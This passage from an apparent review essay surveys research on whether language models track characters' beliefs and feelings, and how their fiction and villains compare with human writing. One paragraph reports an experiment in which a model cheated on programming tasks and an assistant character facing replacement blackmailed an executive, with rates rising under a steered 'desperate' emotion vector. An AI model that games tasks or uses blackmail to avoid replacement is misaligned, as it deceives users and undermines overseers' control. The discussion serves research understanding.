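Programmers gave TALE-SPIN and IPOCL something the programs would otherwise have lacked. Zhang and Davis's procedure added no outside knowledge of the characters. GPT-4.1 produced the traits and first-person accounts itself, and it also wrote the plain stories. So it could already write from a character's perspective, and the instructions got it to do so before writing the story, much as perspective-taking prompts improve models' answers on some social reasoning tests.

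But GPT-4.1 may have had no particular idea of the Wolf's motives until it wrote his account, just as most adults can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper but don't know the answer until they do. Or it may have represented the motives all along and left them out of the plain story because the outline didn't require them. The finished stories would look the same either way. Current models often plan before they answer, so they may already write such notes unprompted, and asking for them might help less.

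The experiment suggests that writing out the characters' perspectives improves stories, although extra detail and editing may explain part of the improvement. It doesn't show that a writer needs this step, since GPT-4.1 wrote complete stories without it and individual raters sometimes preferred them. Those stories don't refute premise 1 either, because the model may have kept track of the characters' minds without writing anything down. To test whether the model needs this tracking, researchers would have to disrupt it inside the network and see whether the characters stop making sense.

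## Whether language models represent characters' beliefs and feelings internally

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person and a model can make identical choices by different processes. Tests of social reasoning therefore have the same weakness as finished stories. Researchers can get more direct evidence by recording and changing the numbers inside the network while it processes a story.

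### What would count as a character model

Suppose a model is partway through *Othello*. It has an internal model of Othello's beliefs if three things are true:

- **Researchers can read the belief from the network.** Something in its activity indicates that Othello thinks Desdemona gave Cassio the handkerchief.
- **The network keeps the belief apart from the facts.** Elsewhere it represents that she dropped it. A network that stored only the facts would have a model of the plot but not of Othello.
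- **The belief affects the text.** If researchers alter it, Othello says or does something different.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) mentions a stricter proposal, under which a belief-like representation should also be accurate, fit with the system's other beliefs and work the same way for every topic.

A language model attaches a long list of numbers to each token, and dozens of layers update the list in turn. Components called attention heads copy information to a token from earlier ones. Researchers use a simple classifier, called a probe, to test whether they can read a piece of information from these numbers. They run many stories through the model, label each story with the right answer and train the probe to predict the label from the numbers.

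A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the belief, such as the word "not" in "does not see". To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers need to change the network's activity and see whether its output changes as predicted, which is called a causal intervention.

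### Noor and the almond milk

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), an early study, shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. It mainly used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story ended with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The study used one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

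Whether the statement was true could be read from many attention heads. For most heads, the probe predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but for a group in the middle layers it was right more than 80% of the time. Noor's belief depends on both whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap, and neither fact alone makes either answer more likely. Such a simple probe can only add up separate clues, so the network had probably already combined the two facts.

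Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activity of the most informative attention heads in the directions the probes had found, and asked the model to choose between two answers about what the character believes.

| Direction of the push | Right when the character saw the change | Right when the character missed it | Right on both versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
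| "The character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "The character believes this, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Shifting the model's activations towards "the character believes this" had no more effect than shifting them in a random direction, even though the probe used to find that direction could identify the character's belief well. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal about the truth masked the effect. Only the direction that contrasted the character's belief with the facts made a large difference, doubling the model's score on false beliefs.

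The push may have produced that result simply by making the model more likely to say that a character is mistaken, whatever the character saw. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the push raised the score on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered the score on true ones from 73% to 63%. The share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. In Mistral, that share rose from 31% to 58%, which is better evidence that the push helped the model tell the two situations apart.

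### How a network looks up what Bob believes

Prakash and colleagues went further and worked out the steps a network takes to reach its answer. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see into the other's container. They then ask the model what Bob believes the bottle contains.

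The network labels each item by its order of appearance, so Bob is labelled as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first drink.

| Layers | What the network does |
| --- | --- |
| 20–34 | Holds the labels "first character" at "Bob" and "first object" at "bottle" |
| 33–38 | Holds copies of both labels at "beer", next to the label "first drink" |
| By 34 | Brings copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle from the question to the end of the prompt |
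| 34–52 | Has matched them with the copies at "beer", and now holds "first drink" at the end of the prompt |
| 52–56 | Uses "first drink" to fetch the word "beer" |

Prakash and colleagues call each matching step a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where one half of a numbered ticket stays with the coat and the owner keeps the other half. This suits a network that processes text from left to right, before any later question is available. Information about the beer can stay where it is, with a ticket attached, until a question comes up.

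The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment that copied the model's internal activity from one story to another. In the first story, Carla's drink is mentioned second and the right answer is "coffee". The second story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so Carla's drink is mentioned first and the right answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activity at the end of the second prompt into the same place in the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because they had copied the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this answer, because the researchers had copied only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories, and it is hard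 to see how a network that merely associated Carla with certain drinks would produce it.

Other versions add who can see whom, as in "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Asked what Carla thinks is in Bob's bottle, the model should answer "unknown". Here the network uses another lookback:

1. It forms a label for the sentence about who can see whom, in layers 10 to 23.
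2. Between layers 24 and 31, the words of the question look back to that sentence.
3. They retrieve something that gives the observing character access to what the other one did. This is probably the observed character's label, though a story with only two characters isn't enough to be sure.

When the researchers replaced the network's activity for "cannot observe" with activity from a story in which the character can observe, the network's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. So the network uses a representation of who saw what.

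But these stories leave out the hardest part of the Sally and Anne test, which is keeping track of a false belief alongside the truth. Carla has no belief about the bottle, rather than a mistaken one. Characters can be mistaken in BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story, and Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears there. The prompt also made the task easier by stating the rules, including that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe.

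It is also debatable how much of this is about minds. Linking Bob, the bottle and the beer would help just as much in answering "What did Bob pour?" Only the step that tracks who can see whom is specifically about knowledge. Still, this sort of bookkeeping may be much of what a complicated plot requires, as van Duijn's account of *Othello* suggests.

Not every model can do the task. Llama-3-70B answered 95% of the questions correctly without the sentences about who can see whom and 92% with them, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 72% and 31%. The researchers chose models that did well, so their account covers how a network succeeds at the task, with little on what happens inside one that fails.

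### Damaging a few parameters

If a network had a distinct part for theory of mind, damaging that part should impair social reasoning and little else. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters (numbers set by training) that matter most for false-belief tasks, excluding those that also matter most for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced the selected parameters, at most five in every 100,000, with an average value.

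Altering selected parameters in Llama-3-8B lowered its score on stories about a moved object from 48% to 20% when the character had a false belief about the object's location. Altering random parameters had no such effect. But the score also fell from 73% to 50.5% when the character had been told about the move, so the damage was not specific to false beliefs. Models altered this way were also worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most did worse on a broad test of general knowledge.

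Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way these networks encode the position of each word. Jamba, a model that encodes position differently, scored slightly higher after the same treatment. A person who kept losing their place on the page would also fail the Sally and Anne test without having lost their theory of mind. The drop is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried about 25 levels of damage on each model and reported the one that lowered its score most. The study shows that these tasks depend on keeping track of the text, but it doesn't locate a separate store of beliefs about other people.

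### Whose feelings the network represents

The evidence on characters' feelings comes from a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had it write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each of 171 emotions, without using the word for the emotion or any direct synonym. A nervous character might wipe his palms on his jeans, for example. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all the stories. The result is an emotion vector, a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

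The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the dose is 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector is more active in the later layers. The user isn't terrified, so the vector can't be tracking the user's feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues think it reflects the model's assessment of the situation. In a story, this response would be closer to a reader's alarm than to a character's.

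The vectors generally represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the words being processed or about to come. While the user is speaking, that is usually the user's emotion. Just before the assistant replies, it is the emotion of the reply. The model also has a separate set of vectors for the other speaker's emotions. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant. The researchers got nearly the same vectors when they renamed the speakers Person 1 and Person 2, or presented the conversation as a story told by the assistant.

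This gives premise 3 some support, because the model uses much the same representations for an invented character's anger as for the anger of the person typing. But it could still be wrong about what the real person feels.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state in a language model, such as a character's grief continuing while she discusses the weather, and did not find one. They trained a probe to identify a character's emotion from 15 possibilities, including in conversations where the character hid it. On new examples of hidden emotion it was right 76% of the time, when guessing would give about 7%. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with hardly any emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the conversations used to train it.

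The network seems instead to retrieve a character's emotion when it becomes relevant. If a text says that one friend is calm and another is anxious, and later refers to the calm friend as "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again in the later layers. This resembles the way Llama looks up Bob's beer. A character's grief could therefore persist through a story even if nothing in the network represents it continuously.

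Sofroniew and colleagues also cite research on more stable traits. One study found that models represent a user's age, gender and socioeconomic status, and that altering these representations changes the models' replies. Another suggests that the assistant's personality is a blend of character types the model learned before post-training, which would make the assistant one of the model's characters.

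*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that each emotion has a consistent, distinct pattern in Claude, whereas the brain activity that goes with a human emotion varies. This difference counts against saying the model has emotions like ours, but it matters less for fiction, since a writer can have a clear and consistent idea of jealousy without being jealous.

### From answering questions to writing stories

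The experiments on belief used very short stories followed by questions. Reading and writing differ less for a language model than for people, because the network does the same calculation on the same preceding text whether the model or somebody else wrote it. So a model that labels Bob and Carla in a story it reads should also label them in a story it writes.

Writing fiction requires more than these tests do, though. In the tests, a question naming a character and an object triggers the lookup, but an author writing a novel gets no such question about what Carla believes. The test stories also state who can see whom, whereas an author has to decide this and remember it for hundreds of pages. An author also has to invent reasons for what people do, and none of the belief experiments involved a motive that the text hadn't supplied.

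The experiment would be closer to fiction if the model had to continue the restaurant story from "Carla picked up Bob's bottle, turned to the customer and said". If Carla hasn't seen Bob fill the bottle, she might ask what is in it. If the researchers then transplanted the activity for "can observe", she should offer the customer a beer. That change in her response would show the model using a character's knowledge to write her dialogue.

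Experiments on feelings have already come closer to this. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude "How does he feel?" without saying who "he" was, and strengthened one emotion vector at a time. Claude invented a man whose feelings matched the vector. With "calm" he leaned back with his hands behind his head, and with "nervous" he waited for a doctor to speak while a clock ticked. The vectors also make words associated with the emotion more likely, which could partly explain these results.

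The vectors influence more than the model's choice of words. When the researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not honestly complete, it cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector suppressed and about 70% with it strengthened, sometimes with no sign of desperation in what it wrote. In another test, an earlier version of the model played Alex, an AI assistant at an invented company who learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Alex blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% with "desperate" strengthened and fell to zero with "calm" strengthened.

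This is the best evidence here that a feeling represented inside a model can change what a character does in an open-ended text. But the assistant plays Alex itself, and the researchers applied the change throughout the test. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model can represent different feelings for two characters in the same scene, as it would have to when writing a desperate Othello and a calm Iago.

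## What stories by current models show about their grasp of people

Premise 2 depends on whether people find a model's stories compelling, regardless of what the model represents internally. The stories also differ from human ones in ways that might show how well models understand people.

### Whether readers like the stories

In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and rate how good and how absorbing it was. They told half of the readers that a person had written the story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Believing that a person had written the story added about 3%, a smaller effect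 than that of the text itself.

In two further experiments, about 900 people read both kinds of story and guessed where each came from. They were right 39% of the time in one and 52% in the other, so they did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

Weisberg thinks readers preferred the AI stories because they are easier to follow. In The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), she says people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience. But the ratings can't show whether ChatGPT has some emotional understanding or an enjoyable short story needs less of it than people think. The study also had many readers but very few stories, so three different human stories might have reversed the result.

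The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a less formal test on his blog, using eight stories of about 350 words, each featuring a demon. ChatGPT wrote four of them. Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Miles Cameron, who have sold around 15 million books between them, wrote the others. *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) reports that 964 people voted on who wrote the first story, but only 474 rated the last. The voters identified three stories correctly, got three wrong and were split on two. They rated ChatGPT's stories higher on average, and their favourite story was by ChatGPT. In a similar test Lawrence ran two years earlier, the human authors did better overall.

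Lawrence's prompt for one of the AI stories specified little more than the length, the subject, a modern setting and "a more literary style". By Chiang's count, the program therefore made almost all the choices in it. But Lawrence points out that AI is best at very short fiction, and that these novelists mostly write long series. He is sure that AI can't write a better book than Hobb can.

AI fiction has also impressed expert readers in some conditions. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues further trained existing models on the work of particular writers. Judges with graduate training in creative writing, who did not know which passages came from a machine, thought the models succeeded in writing short prose in those writers' styles. Mirowski and colleagues add that many writers consider imitation a contrived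 exercise because they want to find their own voice. The models also did not have to decide what voice to write in, which is one of the harder parts of writing, because the books they were trained on had already settled it.

The evidence on novels is thinner. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after a detector flagged it as about 78% AI-generated. If that figure is right, a major publisher thought a largely machine-written novel was worth selling. But a detector can't show how much of the plot a person planned or how many drafts they threw away. Premise 2 looks true for short fiction and ordinary readers, but it remains uncertain for whole novels written without much human help.

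### Where the stories differ from human ones

Readers may miss differences that are clear across thousands of stories. Russell and colleagues took 10,272 human-written short stories from published anthologies. They used one of Google's models to write a prompt that could have led to each story, then gave the prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the human originals, they had more than 61,000 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words each.

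Another model compared 600 of the stories and proposed questions that might separate the human ones from the AI ones, such as how often a story jumps in time. Russell and colleagues settled on 304 questions and had Gemini answer them for every story. They trained a classifier to tell human stories from AI ones using only the answers. Even without the questions about style, it scored 93.2% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

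A classifier that reads the words themselves does better still, at 99.9%. But words are easier to change than plots. When Gemini edited 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults, the score on those stories fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. These are some of the differences that remain when style is left out:

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
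| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 59% | 34% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The text names emotions outright | 8% | 29% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices decide the ending | 69% | 46% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

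The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because editors had chosen the human stories for publication, while the models wrote from a prompt that summarised somebody else's story. A summary is usually tidier than the story it describes, which might explain some of the missing subplots.

The remaining differences could have at least three causes. A language model might represent characters poorly and so make people simpler than they are. It might represent readers poorly and explain things because it can't predict what they will work out. Or it might represent both well, but post-training might have led it to favour clear, kind and tidy stories. This last cause would not count against the claim that language models model minds.

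### The same scene written twice

An invented example shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. Marta has lost her job and hasn't told her husband, Paul. Earlier scenes have shown her leaving for work each morning and spending the day in the public library. An over-explained version of the next morning might read:

> Marta said she had meetings until five. Paul handed her the lunchbox, and she saw her library card tucked in beside the sandwiches. Her chest tightened and her hands went cold. He knew. He knew there were no meetings, and this was his gentle way of telling her that she had nothing to be ashamed of. Sometimes, she realised, love means letting someone keep a secret until they are ready to share it.

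An editor might cut it to this:

> Marta said she had meetings until five. Paul handed her the lunchbox. "You left your library card in the hall," he said. "I put it in with the sandwiches."

To write either version, the writer has to understand that Marta thinks her secret is safe, and that Paul has found out and wants her to know that he knows without making her admit anything. The long version gets all of this right, so its faults don't indicate a weak character model. It is better evidence of a good one than the short version is, because it states what Paul wants. A reader of the short version might be supplying Paul's kindness themselves, as Weizenbaum's users did when they assumed ELIZA had reasons for asking about boats.

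The short version depends much more on the writer's model of the reader, because it works only if readers remember the library and wonder why Paul mentions the card at that moment. A writer who couldn't predict this would be wise to add the explanation, but one who could might still add it after being rewarded many times for making everything clear.

### Why the models explain so much

One reason to suspect that the models' explicitness is a matter of taste is that it is selective. They state the theme more often than human authors do, but they name emotions much less often, leaving readers to infer fear from a tight chest or cold hands. A writer with no idea of what readers can infer would presumably explain the fear too. The models seem instead to have overlearned the advice "show, don't tell" and to apply it to feelings but not to morals. This evidence isn't conclusive, since cold hands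 are such a conventional sign of fear that using them takes little insight into readers.

The same habit appears in models from five companies. Russell and colleagues found that the models' stories resemble each other more than any model's stories resemble the human ones. The companies use similar post-training methods, which could explain the resemblance, but their models also learn from much of the same text. In Il Foglio, Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, favours an explanation based on taste. He thinks the models learn to act like an average, inoffensive and accommodating person who can appeal to almost everyone.

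Chakrabarty's work shows that at least some of the models' habits are easy to change. Russell and colleagues report that training models to imitate human style cut the share of their creative writing that detectors caught from 97% to 3%. However, detectors rely mostly on word choice and sentence structure, so a model whose writing evades detection may still end its stories with a moral.

Explaining the theme might even result from a good model of the reader. Sears and Weisberg's participants were ordinary adults recruited online, and they preferred the stories that were easier to follow. A sentence about what the library card means may help someone who is reading quickly. Russell and colleagues compare the models with authors published in anthologies, whose readers have chosen to read short stories and may enjoy working things out. An explanation that suits the online readers could still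 seem heavy-handed to the anthology readers.

Models can describe an audience's state of mind when prompted to. Mirowski and colleagues' tool, Fabula, has Gemini plan each scene by stating what the audience learns, how it feels, where it should be uncertain and what it will want to find out. This is an explicit model of the reader, though the plan can be wrong about the audience's feelings.

To test this, researchers could show a model the short version of the library scene, along with the earlier scenes, ask what share of readers would realise that Paul knows, and check its estimate against real readers' responses. If the estimate was accurate but the model still added the explanation when writing the scene itself, taste would be the likely cause. Researchers could also have the same network write stories before and after post-training. If the morals appeared only afterwards, post-training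 would almost certainly be the cause.

The difference in twists is better evidence that language models are weak at modelling readers. Human stories more often contain a surprise that makes readers reinterpret earlier scenes, and they use more flashbacks and time jumps to delay what readers find out. Of all the differences in the study, the one in twists is the closest to a false-belief task, because a twist depends on readers believing something false, as Sally does about her marble. The writer has to know what they believe, keep them believing it and make every scene consistent with the truth as well.

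GPT-5.4 subverted expectations in 41% of its stories, compared with 27% to 36% for the other models. The models may differ in how well they understand readers, or only in how inclined they are to write twists. To find out, researchers would have to ask each model for a twist and then test whether the story fooled readers until the right moment.

### Protagonists who learn their lesson

Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, compared the protagonists of 200 stories that people had posted on Reddit with those of 4,400 stories by eight older models, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama, Phi and Mistral. A language model classified each protagonist on eight scales from literary theory. One scale separates characters whose thoughts and motives are clear to the reader from those who remain opaque.

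The AI protagonists were more often stereotypes than the human-written ones, and they were more likely to change during the story. They usually had a clear resolution, while most of the human stories left something about the protagonist unsettled. Brei and colleagues suggest that the models "play it safe". A typical AI protagonist might start out sad, learn something and end up happy.

People and models were much more alike on the scales that seem most relevant to understanding a mind. Both mostly wrote protagonists whose actions, words and inner lives fit together. A writer who couldn't keep track of what a character wanted would struggle to do this for a whole story.

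The larger models also wrote somewhat fewer stereotypes than the smaller ones, but their characters were otherwise nearly identical. In Prakash and colleagues' restaurant stories, by contrast, a large Llama model was far better than a small one at working out who knew what. If tidy, stereotyped protagonists came from a poor grasp of what people know, the larger models should have written noticeably different ones. They didn't, so the cause is probably something that large and small models share, such as the kind of story their developers rewarded.

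These results depend on judgements that are hard even for people. The experts who labelled a sample of the stories agreed only moderately with one another, and Brei and colleagues say the automatic classifier was less reliable than human annotators. Neither problem obviously explains why large and small models had the same results.

The models can also write protagonists who are morally ambivalent or whose stories stay unresolved. When Brei and colleagues gave the same prompt several times, the protagonist's story was often resolved in one version and left open in another. The newer models in Russell and colleagues' study wrote morally ambivalent protagonists less often than human authors did, but often enough to show clearly that they can. An assistant trained to be considerate might prefer decent protagonists, just as it might soften a villain, even if it can imagine worse characters.

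A model's tendency to write simple characters could still matter outside fiction. If it also predicts that everyone in real life will learn from their mistakes and make up in the end, it may give poor advice to someone whose brother never will. We can't tell from its stories whether it would predict this of real people or is only following a convention of plot.

### Feelings and opinions

Wang and Zhou think models can imitate feelings more easily than a stance. They had GPT-5-mini score 100 short stories on a scale of 1 to 5. Fifty were classics by writers such as Chekhov and Woolf, and thirty came from pulp magazines from 1880 to 1950, such as *Weird Tales*. The other twenty were by versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama from 2024 or earlier.

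| What GPT-5-mini scored | Classics | Pulp | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion and psychology | 4.15 | 4.04 | 3.36 |
| Representation of culture and power | 3.96 | 3.83 | 2.55 |
| Philosophical depth | 3.95 | 3.68 | 2.59 |

Wang and Zhou argue that fiction contains so many descriptions of feeling that a model can learn the patterns, while social criticism requires a position from which to criticise. They rely on the pulp stories, which followed a formula for a mass market yet scored almost as well as the classics. They conclude that training models on more fiction would not be enough to close the gap, because even a hack writer has a place in society and takes some view of it. They leave open whether the problem lies in the models' design or in what training rewarded.

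The scores are weak support for this. Wang and Zhou deliberately included five AI stories that people had rated poorly, while the classics had survived more than a century of selection. No human critics scored the stories. In one version of the test, GPT-5-mini saw only each story's title and author, and its average scores hardly changed, even for the AI stories, whose titles gave no information about their quality. Wang and Zhou take this agreement as a sign that the scores are robust, but it may mean that GPT-5-mini was not responding to much in the text.

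In Russell and colleagues' study, stories by the newer models moralise more than human ones but contain fewer specific details. The models refer to specific books and authors about half as often as human writers do (24% against 47%) and tend to avoid naming real brands and places. This makes it hard to tell who is supposed to hold the opinions in their stories. If a narrator says that love requires patience, the reader learns little about who is speaking. Mentioning the closing of a particular factory would place the narrator in a specific time and place.

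This is a weakness in the author model, or a tendency to avoid giving offence. The models may still understand their characters, since a writer can know exactly why Paul put the card in the lunchbox and have nothing interesting to say about unemployment.

### Mistakes about who knows what

The clearest sign of a weak model of characters' minds would be a character who acts on information they couldn't have, or forgets what they wanted a page ago. For example, if Marta told a friend, before Paul handed her the lunchbox, that he had found out, the mistake couldn't be explained as a matter of taste.

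Russell and colleagues don't list errors like this among the main differences they report. That is mildly encouraging, but the study looked for differences in narrative choices, and asking how a story handles time wouldn't show whether a character knows too much.

Other evidence hints that models have trouble keeping a story consistent. Two commenters on Lawrence's results noticed continuity errors in the same AI story, though one thought a human story had some too. In the study of film images discussed in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, people did better than five models at keeping the same characters in the story from one image to the next. Losing track of a character is closer to a failure of mind-modelling than ending with a moral is. However, the gap in overall coherence was small, with people scoring 0.48 and GPT-4o scoring 0.46 under the more detailed of two prompts.

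The models may also be writing stories that give them few chances to make such mistakes. Each subplot adds characters whose knowledge and aims the writer has to track, and nearly four in five AI stories have no subplots. A model could write a flawless story about two people but lose track of who believes what in a plot like that of *Othello*, where several characters are wrong about different things at once.

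GPT-5.4 does write plots about who knows what. It used gossip or rumour to drive the plot in 64% of its stories, more than any other model and more than the human authors. Gossip gives characters different information, some of it false, so GPT-5.4's stories are a good place to look for errors. Researchers could list what each character has seen or heard by the end of every scene, then check whether any character's later words or actions depend on something missing from their list. They could also count the errors in human stories of the same length and complexity to see whether the model makes more.

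## Antagonists: playing a deceiver and planning a deception

An antagonist plants false beliefs on purpose, while gossip may spread them by accident. To write Iago, a writer has to track what is true, what Othello wrongly believes, and what Iago wants him to believe next. If language models are poor at representing minds, the weakness should appear in their scheming characters before it appears in their heroes.

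Writing a schemer takes two skills, giving a deceiver a voice and planning the deception. Researchers have tested them separately.

### From paragons to villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well that year's leading models play characters from novels. Its benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor and describes the character and the scene, which the model then continues. The test set comes from a larger collection in which villains are rare.

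| Moral level | Share of the larger collection | Average score in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists, who put their own interests first | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains, who set out to do harm | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Most of the fall occurs with the egoists, which is consistent with how few AI stories have morally ambivalent protagonists. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) traces the problem further back, to training text dominated by kind and cooperative stories. But egoists are more common than paragons in the collection, and models still play them much worse, so rarity alone is unlikely to explain the problem.

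The scores measure fidelity to the character's listed traits. A language model acts as judge, listing each moment that is out of character and rating its severity from 1 to 5. The score is then

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the total of the severity ratings, *M* is the highest single rating and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates longer performances for having more chances to go wrong.

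In one scene from a fantasy novel, the manipulative queen Maeve tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. In the original, she tries to seduce him, changing her shape to look like other women. GLM-4.6, the Chinese model with the best villain score, wrote a battle of wits full of calculated smiles. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he threatens to send her back in pieces.

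The judge found two flaws in Claude's Maeve, giving away the location of a key (rated 5) and snarling with rage (rated 3). If she speaks five times, she scores 5 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.25. GLM's Maeve has one flaw, a reckless provocation rated 4, so if she also speaks five times, she scores 5 − 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.35.

The average gap between paragons and villains is 0.59, about what a character loses under the formula if the worst flaw is one point more severe. Speaking four more times without a new flaw would make up for it, so the formula may be unfair to villains who say little.

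Yi and colleagues report that models do worst with traits such as deceit, which safety training discourages, but the figures for individual traits don't support that explanation very well. Deceitful villains lost a lot, 3.54 points on average, but the 23 loyal villains lost even more, 3.74, and nothing in safety training discourages loyalty. Loyal paragons lost 3.43, about the same as malicious villains.

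Another possible problem is that a language model used as a judge may share the weaknesses of the models it is judging. It might, for instance, rate a charming manipulator as not cruel enough. But human raters found a similar pattern in a later study by Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. On a five-point scale, they gave one model 3.63 for scenes with mostly moral characters and 3.39 for scenes with mostly immoral ones. The other model they rated got 3.19 and 2.69. Only one person rated each sample, but the gap doesn't seem to be caused purely by the automatic judge.

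Asking the models to reason first did not raise their average villain score. Across seven models that can work with or without reasoning, the average was 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it. If the models were failing only because they hadn't first worked out who knew what, reasoning should have helped.

### A deception in four moves

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested planning without role-play. Its experiment, NCP-ExploreToM, gives a model a list of beliefs that certain characters should end up with. The model can only move people and objects and change an object's settings. It can't tell the characters anything, so it has to control what each one sees.

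In one practice task for the human participants, Olivia has to end up in the conference room, believing that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it is really in the filing cabinet. Everyone starts in the same room. People know only what they have seen, and they can't see inside a closed container. This plan works:

| Move | What Olivia sees | Where she thinks the laptop is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put the laptop in the drawer | The laptop going in | The drawer |
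| Send Olivia out | Nothing in the conference room | The drawer |
| Move the laptop to the cabinet | Nothing in the conference room | The drawer |
| Bring Olivia back | A closed drawer and a closed cabinet | The drawer |

This is the Sally and Anne story, except that the model has to devise the plot instead of answering a question about it. The order of the moves matters because Olivia will have no belief about the laptop if she leaves too early, and a true one if she leaves too late.

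Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Liam has to think, wrongly, that Olivia believes the laptop is in the drawer. The planner can let them both watch it being put there, send Liam away, and then move it to the cabinet while Olivia watches. This is third-order if we count the planner's own aim, like Iago's scheme. Some tasks combine up to three such goals, and the final arrangement has to satisfy them all.

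Of the 600 tasks, 440 required at least one false belief. GPT-5 succeeded on 80% of those 440, compared with 55% for the 40 human participants, and no other model beat the humans. On tasks with only true beliefs, people and GPT-5 did about equally well (89% and 88%). Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, succeeded on 86% of the true-belief tasks but none of the false-belief tasks. Giving someone a true belief takes much less theory of mind, because the planner doesn't have to hide anything.

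GPT-5 can therefore plan a simple deception, but an author has to do more. Olivia goes wherever the planner sends her without wondering why, whereas Iago has to give Othello a reason to stand where he can see Cassio but can't hear him. The tasks also give the planner no motive, but a reader will want to know why Iago deceives Othello. GPT-5 may also have relied partly on the wording of the tasks, because its success rate varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base, even though the underlying tasks were the same.

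Planning is harder when the deceiver first has to find out what the victim thinks. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 to win over a simple bot by choosing which facts to reveal. o3 succeeded 65% of the time when it could see what the bot knew and wanted, and 6% when it had to ask. People succeeded 22% and 29% of the time, respectively. Novelists usually have the easier task because they decide what their characters know and want. A model could therefore plot deceptions well in fiction and still be poor at working out what a stranger believes.

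### Three models in both studies

There are two obvious explanations for weak villains. The model may be unable to represent a deceiver, or it may be able to represent one while post-training keeps it from giving that deceiver a voice. Three models took part in both the villain study and the belief-planning study, though newer versions have since replaced them. These are their results with reasoning switched on:

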